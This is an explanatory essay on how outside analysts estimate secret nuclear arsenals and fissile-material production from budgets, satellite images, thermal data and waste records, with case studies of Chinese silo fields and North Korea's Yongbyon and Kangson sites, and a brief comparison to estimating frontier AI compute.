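# Open-source technical analysis of weapons programs, and its use on frontier AI

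## What outside analysts work from

Open-source technical analysis means estimating quantities that a government or company keeps secret, using only information that anyone can lawfully obtain or buy. The term comes from intelligence work and is unrelated to open-source software. The practice has the longest history in nuclear weapons. Since the early 1980s, people without security clearances have estimated how many warheads a country holds, how much plutonium it has produced, how far its missiles can fly and how powerful its test explosions were. In recent years, other analysts have applied similar reasoning to the most capable AI systems and the data centers that train them.

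The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a US research group, estimates that the world's military stockpiles hold 9,745 warheads. It warns that its figures are significantly uncertain because most nuclear-armed states publish essentially nothing about the size of their arsenals. The United States disclosed its total between 2010 and 2018, but the Trump administration stopped the practice in 2019.

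### Nuclear terms

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain it. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Analysts measure the effort this takes, and a plant's capacity, in separative work units (SWU). HEU contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium contains about 90 percent or more.

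Plutonium has to be made in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, becomes uranium-239, and decays through neptunium-239 into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. To find how much of either material a country has left for weapons, analysts draw up a material balance by adding up what the country produced and subtracting known uses and losses.

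The technical literature uses terms for weapons more precisely than everyday speech. *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and Hoenig, 1984), the reference work that launched the field, distinguishes a nuclear device, which can explode in a test but cannot be reliably delivered, from a warhead, which is mass-produced, predictable and can be carried by a missile or aircraft. The missile or aircraft is called the delivery vehicle. One vehicle may hold several warheads (the US Minuteman III missile had three in 1983), so the number of missiles can differ from the number of warheads.

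The stockpile consists of warheads in military custody, deployed or in reserve. Analysts count retired warheads that await dismantlement separately. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2024*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) estimated a total US inventory of 5,044 warheads, of which 1,336 were retired but intact, leaving 3,708 in the stockpile. A reader who compares one publication's inventory with another's stockpile will mistake this difference in definition for a disagreement.

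### How the field began

In 1980 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, began sponsoring research for an encyclopedia of nuclear weapons. Two physicists, Thomas Cochran and Milton Hoenig, wrote the first volume with William Arkin, who had been an intelligence analyst with the US Army in Berlin. They worked from congressional hearing transcripts, budgets, unclassified reports and the government's answers to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The volume appeared in 1984 and put the US arsenal at about 26,000 warheads of 24 types. This was somewhat above the figure the government released for that year a quarter of a century later.

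Officials at the Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, then called Cochran and Arkin in and asked where the numbers came from. "They thought there was a leak in the system," Cochran recalled in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Private sleuths pierced nuclear veil*. This is his own account, given decades later, and the officials' alarm is weak evidence that the numbers were accurate. But it fits the book's foreword, in which Frank von Hippel, a theoretical physicist at Princeton, had written that the book's most important message was that anyone could write it. Public sources contained enough information for a fully informed debate on nuclear policy, and members of Congress, journalists and activists no longer had to depend on what officials chose to tell them.

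Von Hippel had learned to distrust official numbers in a dispute about nuclear power. In 1977 he sat on a panel that reviewed the US program for breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. In von Hippel and Kurokawa's *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), he recalls a government projection of nuclear capacity equivalent to about a thousand large reactors in the United States by 2000. When he asked for its basis, the briefer withdrew the projection and later told him privately that he had lowered the numbers a little because President Carter was more antinuclear than President Ford. An industry forecast, based on a proprietary economic model with about a thousand parameters, was about the same. Von Hippel found that the model assumed the price of electricity would keep falling, which the utility presidents on the panel did not expect. US nuclear capacity levelled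 off at about a hundred reactors.

In the early 1980s, when a popular movement was demanding a freeze on the nuclear arms race, von Hippel looked for a part of the proposal that he could analyze. He chose a production cutoff, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making fissile material for weapons. Numbers were needed for negotiation as well as for public education, because inspectors can never rule out every violation and negotiators must decide how large a violation matters. *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons*, which he wrote with David Albright and Barbara Levi for Scientific American in 1985, proposed a standard. Verification would be adequate if it could detect, within a few years, secret production that enlarged a superpower's stockpile by more than 1 percent a year.

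Inspectors can't apply a threshold of one percent of the US weapons stocks without knowing how large the stocks are, so the Princeton group estimated them at no less than 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium and roughly 100 tonnes of plutonium. That set the threshold at about five tonnes of uranium or one tonne of plutonium a year. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons, treats the diversion of eight kilograms of plutonium as significant.

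The group conceded that violations below its own threshold could still supply hundreds of warheads a year, but argued that these would make little difference when tens of thousands already existed. Others rejected any standard that depended on the size of existing arsenals. According to von Hippel, Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan administration defense official, told a congressional hearing in 1989 that he would oppose a cutoff if even an ounce of plutonium were uncertain. A better estimate could not have settled this disagreement over how much uncertainty to accept, but the two sides needed some estimate to see that this was where they disagreed.

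Officials have since used outside analysts' estimates directly in debate. In December 2010, a Senate committee considered New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Senator John Kerry used an estimate of Russia's shorter-range weapons by Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists and his co-author Robert Norris during that debate (Kristensen, 2011, *Nuclear Research Highlighted by Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

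### From a trace to an estimate

The methods of the field differ in their physics and share a line of reasoning:

1. Find a trace, something observable that the hidden activity leaves behind, such as heat, a gas, a building or a payment.
2. Link the trace to the hidden quantity with a physical or engineering model.
3. Calculate an estimate, with a range for its error.
4. Check the result against a source that does not share the same data or assumptions.

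US plutonium makes a short example. In the 1980s the Department of Energy kept its plutonium total secret but had released the heat output of its production reactors since 1951. That heat is the trace. The model is nuclear physics: a kilogram of uranium-235, completely fissioned, releases about 960 megawatt-days of energy, and these reactors made about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium for each kilogram fissioned. If *E* is the heat in megawatt-days, the plutonium in kilograms is therefore

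$$M_{\text{Pu}} \approx 0.9 \times \frac{E}{960}$$

Reactors that run at 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year produce 1,095,000 megawatt-days of heat, and therefore about 1,030 kilograms of plutonium. Von Hippel, Albright and Levi applied this reasoning to the Department's records and estimated that the weapons stockpile held about 100 tonnes of plutonium. Cochran and Hoenig had already reached a similar figure.

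That agreement is some evidence that the estimates are right, but less than it seems, because both teams depended on what the US government had released and knew each other's work. Von Hippel wrote the *Databook*'s foreword and supplied information for it. A second calculation guards against an arithmetic slip or a forgotten correction, but an error in the government's records could affect both. Analysts would much rather test an estimate against ground truth, a reliable direct figure, and in the nuclear case they had to wait years for one.

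The error range deserves the same suspicion. *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986), a fuller account of the work, gives two uncertainties, of 18 and 13 tonnes, for one part of its uranium estimate. It combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 22 tonnes, whereas simple addition would give 31. This method assumes that the errors are independent, so that one will often partly offset the other. If a single mistaken assumption pushes both numbers in the same direction, the errors don't offset each other and the true error is larger than the published range.

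### The sources and their faults

Kristensen's sources include budget documents, treaty disclosures, Freedom of Information Act requests and satellite images, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, one of his funders. Each type of source can mislead in a different way, and much of an analyst's skill is knowing how.

Official documents and budgets contain the most detail, but officials write them for a purpose. In 1982 the State Department released an undated memorandum giving the size of the US stockpile in the 1940s. Cochran and colleagues, who used its numbers, noted that the release served to rebut reports of a nuclear build-up. The numbers may be accurate, but the choice of which years to publish was political. Budgets record intentions, which can change. *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Arkin, Cochran and Hoenig 1984) listed a program for about 1,000 new nuclear artillery shells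 that the next year's budget had cancelled.

Freedom-of-information releases can contain facts that no official would volunteer. But requesters have to know what to ask for, and agencies delete the sensitive passages. The releases also come late, so they usually describe only the past well.

Treaty data are exact, but only under the treaty's own counting rules. New START counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it could carry, while Arkin and colleagues reported that a B-52 of the 1980s carried between 12 and 26 nuclear weapons. An analyst who took the treaty total as the actual number of warheads would be wrong by a wide margin.

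Satellite and aerial imagery shows what stood at a place on a given day, but analysts have to infer what is inside a building. In 1985 the Princeton group warned that photographs alone might not identify a centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium in fast-spinning cylinders. Such plants look far less distinctive than the huge diffusion plants that came before them. Forged imagery is a newer worry. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists criticized a Google feature that produces what the federation called deepfake satellite imagery.

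Records from instruments such as seismometers, air samplers and heat sensors don't depend on how anyone describes an event. Analysts who use them typically go wrong by attributing a signal to the wrong source, because an instrument records everything that reaches it. The Soviet Union had published no reactor data, so von Hippel, Albright and Levi estimated its plutonium production from German measurements of krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes into the air when a plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. They subtracted what weapon tests and other countries' plants had released and attributed the rest to the Soviet Union. Any error in the subtractions therefore became an error in the Soviet figure, which is one reason they later offered it only as a rough upper bound. Soviet censors still considered the figure sensitive enough to keep the article out of the magazine's Russian edition for almost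 two years. For Soviet highly enriched uranium, the three analysts found no usable trace.

Company filings and permits matter much more for analyzing AI than for analyzing warheads. A listed company that misstates its spending to a regulator risks legal penalties, so its filings are fairly dependable on what they cover. But a single line of capital spending may combine chips, land and buildings for several businesses, and a reported order doesn't show that anything has been delivered. Permits give a location, a named applicant (often an obscure subsidiary) and an upper limit, such as the number of generators allowed on a site. Developers often request more than they will use at first, and some never build.

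Press reports and social media can lead an analyst to any of these records, but they can also make a claim look better supported than it is. PIR Center's *Nuclear Newcomers Club* describes an "echo effect" in which one report spreads so widely that the number of publications makes it look reliable. Ten articles that rest on one anonymous official amount to one source, so analysts have to do the tedious work of tracing each claim back to the document or measurement where it started. The *Databook* footnotes its claims to original documents where possible, admits to many gaps and asks readers to send in corrections.

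### AI terms and the parallel question

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model better predicts text, images or other data. The data is cut into small units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Training consists of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as the multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second.

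The chips are specialized processors, many of them from the US company Nvidia, and thousands of them work together in a data center. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. A training run achieves only a share of its chips' peak rate, and engineers call that share utilization. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak rate. They describe a data center's electricity supply by its IT power, the power its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

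A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for others to download and examine. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and usually the model's size and training details too.

An outsider studying closed frontier models faces a problem much like the one the *Databook* addressed. The hidden quantities are the number of chips a company controls, the compute it spent on a model, the model's size and what the model can do. The visible traces are power lines and cooling plant, chip sales, permits, and the speed and price at which a model answers. It is unclear whether the links from those traces to the hidden quantities are reliable enough to support an estimate. A gram of fissioned uranium-235 gives the same heat in every reactor and every decade, whereas the amount of computation a megawatt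 of electricity can power changes with each generation of chips. Nuclear analysts also eventually got official figures to check their estimates against, and AI companies may or may not provide such figures.

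## Reading weapons sites in satellite images

Detailed satellite images of weapons sites were government secrets until about 2000, when companies began to sell pictures sharp enough to show a single truck. Outside analysts now use them to find sites, follow construction and judge whether a plant is running. The weapons work is usually indoors or underground, so they infer it from what it needs nearby, such as cooling, roads, fences and power.

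### What the sensors record

Most commercial images come from electro-optical sensors, which record reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared wavelengths and produce something like an aerial photograph. These sensors need daylight and a clear sky. Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat surfaces give off, so they also work at night, though clouds block them too. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. They work through cloud and darkness, but their images are harder to interpret.

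Resolution is the length of ground that one side of a pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* counts an image as high-resolution if that length is under one meter. The differences are larger than they sound, because a pixel is a square: a building fills a hundred times as many pixels at 1 meter as at 10 meters. North Korea's newest uranium enrichment plant, at about 120 by 47 meters, would appear roughly like this:

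| Resolution | Size of the plant in pixels | What an analyst can usually recognize |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m (thermal) | about 1 | A patch warmer or cooler than its surroundings |
| 10 m | 12 by 5 | Cleared land, large buildings, a repeating layout |
| 3 m | 40 by 16 | Separate buildings, excavations, construction shelters |
| 1 m | 120 by 47 | Exact outlines, walls, trucks |
| 30 cm | 400 by 157 | Types of vehicle, cooling units, roof vents |

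Sharper images cost more and cover less ground. The federation gives commercial prices of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Coarser images from the European Sentinel satellites (10-meter resolution at best) and the American Landsat satellites are free. Analysts therefore tend to use coarse images to search and sharp ones to identify what they find.

### From a candidate to an identification

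An analyst first finds a candidate site, either through a tip, such as a defector's account or a leaked intelligence assessment, or by scanning wide areas for a pattern. The analyst then compares the site with facilities whose purpose is known. For example, *Monitoring Uranium Mining and Milling in China and North Korea* (2018) proposes studying the features of known uranium mines and mills in China, such as waste ponds and piles of crushed rock, and then looking for the same features in North Korea.

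A series of images taken over time shows when work began, how fast it went and whether vehicles still come and go. Images from the construction period are the most useful, because an analyst can see walls, columns and floors until the roof goes on.

Measurement is mostly a matter of counting pixels, with an error of about one pixel at each edge. Heights come from shadows. If *L* is the length of a shadow on level ground and θ is the sun's angle above the horizon, the height is

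$$h = L \tan\theta$$

When the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a building that casts a 12-meter shadow is about 10 meters high. Misjudging the end of the shadow by one pixel changes the height estimate by 0.8 meters at 1-meter resolution and by 2.5 meters at 3-meter resolution.

The analyst then looks for confirmation from sources other than overhead images, such as an inspector's report, a trade record or a photograph taken on the ground. Finding it is often the hardest part, and identifications differ mainly in how much confirmation analysts could find.

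### China's missile silo fields

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, reported that China was building 120 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) near Yumen, in the western desert. They had spent weeks studying commercial satellite images, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). In 2020 the Pentagon had estimated China's entire ICBM force at around 100.

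Lewis and Eveleth explain in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that temporary shelters over the construction sites at Yumen helped analysts recognize the silo field. Analysts had already seen such shelters at Jilantai, a Chinese missile training area, where parts of a silo were visible outside. At Yumen the shelters stood about 3 kilometers apart, and trenches, presumably for cables, ran from each of several possible launch control centers to ten construction sites. Some earlier images also showed circular holes that workers later covered.

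High-resolution images alone would not have been enough, because each one covers about 30 square miles and the field covers about 700. Lewis and Eveleth used images with 3-meter resolution from the US company Planet, which photographs the area almost daily. Even so, they first concluded that construction had started after February 2021. When they went back through older images, they found work from March 2020 that they had missed.

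Once analysts knew the pattern, they found more silo fields. In July Matt Korda spotted a second one near Hami, 380 kilometers to the northwest. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports domes over at least 14 silos and cleared soil for another 19, and says the grid's outline suggested there would eventually be about 110. Only 33 sites were visible and the rest were a projection, but the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* described the find as 110 additional silos. In August the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reported a third field, near Ordos, from Sentinel-2 images. It knew of no Chinese missile unit nearby and relied on the spacing, the excavations and the domes.

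The shelters could still have covered something else. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes several checks. A radar image of one dome at Yumen showed the frame of an airlock and activity at the center, but little more. Sharper images of another Chinese site, which had a similar but tighter grid, showed wind turbines. The best evidence came when builders took down more than 40 shelters. The cleared sites at Yumen had what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, and roads with wide turns suited to missile transporters. At Jilantai, where work was further along, images had shown a six-meter-wide hole inside a shallower one, and later what appeared to be a missile being loaded. The analysts had called the sites silos before the shelters came off, so the removal could have proved them wrong. China had neither confirmed nor denied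 the finding, though US military officials appeared to have confirmed it.

The images don't show how many missiles the silos will hold, and any estimate of warheads based on the silo fields depends on that number. Lewis strongly suspected that China was building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would have to aim at all of them. The United States had once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles for the same reason. Eveleth, looking at the same images, was neutral.

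The analysts also disagreed about the area of the Yumen field, which images can show. Lewis and Eveleth put it at 700 square miles, or about 1,800 square kilometers, while the Federation of American Scientists put it at about 800 square kilometers. A square grid with 3-kilometer spacing gives each silo 9 square kilometers, so 120 silos would fill about 1,080 square kilometers. The two groups probably drew the boundary in different places.

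### Yongbyon: is the plant running?

Yongbyon, about 100 kilometers north of Pyongyang, is the only place where North Korea produces plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had no inspectors in the country since April 2009 and follows the site largely through satellite images, as outside analysts do.

The older reactor at Yongbyon, known as the 5 MWe reactor after its planned electrical output in megawatts, releases its heat into the Kuryong River when it runs, so the main sign of operation is water leaving the discharge pipe. From such signs, the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) identified eleven shutdowns of a few days each over the preceding year, and one of up to 26 days. Knowing when the reactor ran is the first step toward estimating how much plutonium it made.

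Flowing water shows only that the pumps are on, so analysts also look for warmth. In early 2022, *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies' Beyond Parallel project, reported a semicircle of open water around the discharge pipe in an otherwise frozen river. The same images showed some warmth at the reprocessing and centrifuge plants, but Beyond Parallel concluded only that people were occupying those buildings.

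The IAEA and 38 North, a North Korea program at the Stimson Center in Washington, disagree about whether the newer light-water reactor at Yongbyon has reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. The IAEA saw a strong, almost continuous outflow of water from October 2023, and steam and melting ice during a cold spell that December. It concluded that the water was warm and that the reactor had reached criticality. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) tracked the outflow as it stopped and started through 2024 and 2025, and judged that the reactor was probably still in the tests that precede fuel loading. A reactor can't reach criticality without fuel, so one of these conclusions must be wrong. The warm water favors the IAEA's conclusion but doesn't prove it, because engineers also run hot tests before loading fuel, in which the pumps heat the coolant.

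Beyond Parallel compared monthly Landsat thermal images from January 2022 to March 2024 with what was already known about operations at Yongbyon. It found no false positives, meaning strong heat signals while a facility was idle, but it did find false negatives, months when a facility was reportedly active but gave off little detectable heat. It attributes the false negatives partly to the valley around the reprocessing plant and to heat-absorbing roofs. A strong heat signal is therefore good evidence that a plant is running, but a weak signal is little evidence that it is idle.

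North Korea may have further weakened the already weak heat signals from its Yongbyon reactor. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* describes a Landsat image of November 3 in which the renovated reactor building, at 3 to 4°C, was cooler than its surroundings, while warm water still flowed into the river. Daily NK presumes that builders had added insulation. But 38 North noted that workers resealed or replaced the roof and painted the walls between April and August 2025, and a new surface can also change a thermal reading. Either way, an analyst who looked only at the building would have missed that the reactor was running.

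Activity at the reprocessing plant can show up as smoke from the plant that supplies its steam. 38 North saw smoke throughout the spring of 2025, along with regular vehicle traffic at the building that receives used fuel, and inferred that a reprocessing campaign was probably under way. Smoke alone would have been weaker evidence, because when the steam plant ran for about two months in 2023, the IAEA thought waste treatment or maintenance could explain it.

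### Kangson: a disputed identification

Centrifuge plants are harder to recognize than reactors because they fit in ordinary industrial buildings, use modest power and give off little heat. In 2018 researchers at the James Martin Center concluded that a large building at Kangson, on the outskirts of Pyongyang, was a secret enrichment plant. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) made their conclusion public.

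The evidence included a single large hall, a kilometer-long perimeter wall and snow that melted on the roof, which suggested constant heat inside. A monument suggested that the country's leader had made a visit that state media never reported. A US government source said this was the site that intelligence agencies called Kangson. Skeptics questioned the location from the start. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that it pointed to another purpose, whereas The Diplomat argued that good roads would help with deliveries.

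The most detailed objection came from Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). He granted that the middle halls could hold 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges of the Pakistani P-2 design. But images from 2003, when the building was still under construction, suggested a second story with a heavy concrete floor. Centrifuges stand on concrete pads weighing hundreds of kilograms, which he thought too heavy for an upper floor. Engineers would hesitate to put centrifuges beneath that floor in case it collapsed. The hall also looked higher than the six meters P-2 centrifuges need.

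He also saw no air conditioning units like those at Yongbyon and no building for decontaminating broken centrifuges. A plant of that size should receive or send out 40 to 60 cylinders of uranium gas a year, but governments that watched the site had told a United Nations panel that they had noticed none. He added that monuments and fences are common at North Korean factories. He concluded that Kangson was probably a workshop that made centrifuge parts, and that only an on-site inspection could establish its function.

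The same argument arose in 2024 over a new annex at Kangson, where builders put up a wall about 120 meters long and 12 meters from the main building. NK News' *North Korea expanding suspected uranium enrichment site, satellite imagery shows* said the annex could make room for more centrifuges. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (2024) interpreted the space as storage rooms, workshops or offices, based on the partitions inside.

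In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un in a centrifuge hall, without saying where it was. Lewis told The Independent that the annex in the photographs had an odd shape and an unusual set of columns and beams, which strongly matched satellite images of Kangson under construction. "It is an enrichment plant," he said. Heinonen still considered the partitioned annex unsuitable for centrifuges, according to Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site*.

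Later events at Yongbyon weakened his case further. In June 2025 the IAEA said it was watching a building there with "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant". In *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, Lair and Lewis (2025) matched the description to a construction site they had been following. By November, 38 North had seen six possible heat exchangers along one wall, which would suit a centrifuge hall. This reasoning was partly circular, since the building's resemblance to Kangson is evidence of enrichment only if Kangson is an enrichment plant.

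The IAEA compared photographs of a visit by Kim in June 2026 with satellite images from the building's construction and identified it as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The photographs indicate cascades (groups of connected centrifuges) on both the upper and lower floors. North Korean engineers had evidently adopted the arrangement that Heinonen considered unlikely.

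This removes one of the better reasons for doubt, though it doesn't prove what is inside Kangson. The IAEA now calls Kangson an enrichment facility and reports signs that the annex began operating in January 2026. The evidence clearly favors enrichment, although no inspector has been inside.

### What defeats the method

Burying a plant is the most effective way to hide it from satellites. Furukawa (2021), in *Construction activities near Chamjin-ri and Kangson*, traced widened roads to at least two entrances to underground facilities in a mountain near Kangson. An analyst can see the entrance and the road and measure the heap of excavated rock, but can't see what the tunnels contain.

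Decoys imitate the known signatures that analysts look for. In the 1980s China reportedly dug shallow holes and disguised them as missile silos. Lewis and Eveleth cite this history to explain why some of China's new silos might stay empty.

Ordinary buildings are hard to interpret even at sites that analysts know well. In the autumn of 2026 North Korea added an extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, saw a large hall without dividing walls, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex expansion may boost weapons-grade uranium production* (2026). It thought the hall might produce weapon-grade uranium, but listed reactor-grade uranium, support equipment and research as other possible uses. Any estimate of the hall's output therefore depends on a guess about its purpose.

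Gaps between images hide short events. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) had 19 thermal images for a ten-month period, and seven were too cloudy to use. Such gaps matter when interpreting Heinonen's missing cylinders. Suppose a plant makes 50 transfers a year, and each leaves a truck in view for three hours at a random time. A truck is visible for 150 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 1.7 percent. Twelve images a year would have a 19 percent chance of showing a truck at least once, and weekly images about 59 percent. The absence of trucks in occasional commercial images is therefore weak evidence that no transfers took place, although governments with more frequent coverage can infer more from it.

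### Access to images in 2025 and 2026

Outside analysts also depend on a few companies, chiefly Planet and Vantor (called Maxar until October 2025) in the United States and Airbus in Europe, and on the governments that license them. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's accounts on a portal through which it shares commercial images with partners, and restored them within about a week. The order covered images the government had bought and did not bar other customers, but it showed how quickly users can lose access to images that someone else pays for and controls.

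Images of North Korea remained available. 38 North published Airbus pictures of Yongbyon from October and November 2025, and Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) used one from April 2026. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's Yongbyon expansion raises uranium output concerns*, images taken on November 6, 2026 showed the new extension. Licenses still limit what analysts can share, and Beyond Parallel's notice forbids republication without permission. A reader may therefore see an annotated picture but be unable to check related unpublished images. Free Landsat and Sentinel images have few of these limits but show less detail.

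### What an empty search is worth

Analysts often search and find nothing. How much this should reassure them depends on what they believed beforehand and on how good the search was. Let *p* be the prior, the probability before the search that a hidden site exists, and *d* the probability that the search would find it if it did. If a search never mistakes an innocent building for a weapons site, the probability that remains after it finds nothing is

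$$P(\text{site} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If the prior probability of a hidden site is 20 percent and a search has a 70 percent chance of detecting one, 20 of 100 such cases would have a hidden site. The search would find 14 of them and miss 6. It would also find nothing in the 80 cases without a site. Of the 86 cases where the search finds nothing, 6, or about 7 percent, would have a hidden site. Finding nothing therefore cuts the probability by almost two thirds but doesn't bring it near zero.

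The result depends heavily on *d*. At 90 percent detection the remaining probability is 2.4 percent, but at 30 percent it is 15 percent, not far below the prior. Yet *d* usually has the least evidence behind it of any number in the calculation. The prior has at least some. Heinonen, for example, used the history of North Korea's purchases and technology transfers to argue that it should have at least three enrichment-related sites. To measure *d*, analysts would need to know how many hidden sites earlier searches had missed, and they learn of a miss only when another source reveals it. For example, the first enrichment plant at Yongbyon was inside North Korea's most closely watched nuclear complex, but the public learned of it after a Stanford University delegation visited in 2010.

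Tests at known plants only partly show how well analysts can find hidden ones. Beyond Parallel could count false negatives at Yongbyon because it knew where to look and roughly when the facilities had been running. A government that wants to hide a new plant will choose a design unlike the ones analysts have studied, so the detection rate at known sites is probably higher than the rate at hidden ones.

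Repeating the search doesn't necessarily help either. If a second search had an independent 70 percent chance of success, another empty result would lower the probability from 7 percent to about 2 percent. But if the first search had a 30 percent chance of failure because three in ten plausible designs are underground and invisible from above, the second search would miss the same designs, and the probability would stay at 7 percent. To lower it, the analyst would have to look for a different kind of trace, such as a record of someone buying centrifuge parts, and find none.

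## Estimating plutonium and enriched uranium production

Warm water in the Kuryong River is evidence that the Yongbyon reactor is running, but it doesn't show how much plutonium the reactor makes. To estimate that, an analyst needs to know the reactor's thermal power and how many days it ran. For an enrichment plant, the analyst needs to know its capacity in separative work units. The formulas that convert these inputs into kilograms are short and rest on well-established physics. Most of the error comes from the inputs and from estimating how much material went to non-weapons uses.

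### Plutonium from a reactor's heat

As in the earlier US example, a reactor's plutonium output rises with its heat. If *P* is the reactor's thermal power (its heat output) in megawatts, *t* the number of days it runs at that power, and *k* the yield in grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the plutonium in grams is

$$M = k\,P\,t$$

For most of the US military reactors, von Hippel and colleagues calculated a yield of 0.86 grams, with an error of about 5 percent. For every gram of weapon-grade plutonium that such a reactor makes, about 1.09 grams of uranium-235 and 0.12 grams of earlier plutonium fission inside it. A gram of uranium-235 releases 0.96 megawatt-days of heat and a gram of plutonium 0.98, so the heat that accompanies each gram of output is

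$$1.09 \times 0.96 + 0.12 \times 0.98 \approx 1.16 \text{ megawatt-days}$$

and one gram divided by 1.16 gives 0.86. The shorter calculation in that example, which credits all the heat to uranium-235, gives 0.94. A round figure of 0.9 is good enough for most purposes.

A fixed ratio of plutonium to heat is accurate enough only at low burnup, which is the heat operators draw from each tonne of fuel before they remove it. The longer the fuel stays in, the more of its plutonium fissions or absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which weapon builders don't want. One reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, ran its fuel to about 2,850 megawatt-days per tonne and yielded only 0.7 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Operators can also use neutrons to make other materials. Some US reactors made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that nuclear weapons need, and produced 72 fewer grams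 of plutonium for each gram of tritium. An outsider who knows a reactor's heat output exactly but not how its operators managed the fuel can easily misestimate its plutonium production by 20 percent.

For Yongbyon, the heat itself is uncertain. The reactor's thermal power is several times the 5 megawatts of electricity in its name. If it produces 20 megawatts of heat for 300 days a year at the round yield, it makes

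$$0.9 \times 20 \times 300 = 5{,}400 \text{ grams}$$

or 5.4 kilograms of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2024 report makes 300 days plausible for that year. If its eleven short shutdowns lasted three to five days each and the long one 26 days, the reactor ran for 284 to 306 days. In years with fewer images or longer stoppages, the operating time is much harder to pin down. Using 0.86 instead of 0.9 lowers the result only to 5.2 kilograms, and an error of 10 percent in the power moves it by half a kilogram. But if all an analyst can say is that the reactor ran for somewhere between 150 and 330 days, the answer lies anywhere from 2.7 to 5.9 kilograms. The outflow of water doesn't settle the power level either.

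To find how much of this plutonium is available for weapons, an analyst also has to estimate when the operators unloaded the fuel and how much of it they reprocessed.

### A check on the US plutonium figure

Estimating U.S. production avoided these difficulties because analysts had the Department of Energy's records of the heat its reactors produced. From these, Von Hippel and colleagues calculated totals of 57.5 million megawatt-days for the reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, and 57.2 million for the eight original reactors at Hanford. At 0.86 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the two sites produced an estimated 99 ± 5 tonnes.

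They then subtracted 4 tonnes for tritium production, 3 for weapons tests, 2 for processing losses, 1 for other isotopes and 1 for miscellaneous uses, and added 1 tonne of British plutonium and 1 tonne that the Department had upgraded from a lower grade. This left 90 ± 7 tonnes at the start of 1984. The Department planned to upgrade up to 15 tonnes more. Counting that as 8 ± 8 tonnes brings the total to 98 ± 11, close to the round 100 tonnes in the three authors' Scientific American article.

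Before the Department released the heat data, the same three had used radioactive waste to estimate plutonium production. Fission produces strontium-90 and cesium-137, which have half-lives of about 30 years and stay in the waste after reprocessing. The tanks at Hanford held about 250 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of the two together, and those at Savannah River held about 260 million. Each gram of plutonium produced should have left 7.5 curies. They divided the total by that figure, corrected for decay and excluded waste from fuel that had made a lower grade of plutonium, which gave an estimate of 87 to 95 tonnes.

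The estimate from waste should be compared with the 99 ± 5 tonnes estimated from heat before corrections, because tritium production also leaves fission products in the waste. The midpoints differ by about 8 percent, which is good agreement between two quite different measurements, although the US government supplied both. An analyst who knew only what was in a country's waste tanks would therefore have most of the information needed to estimate its plutonium production.

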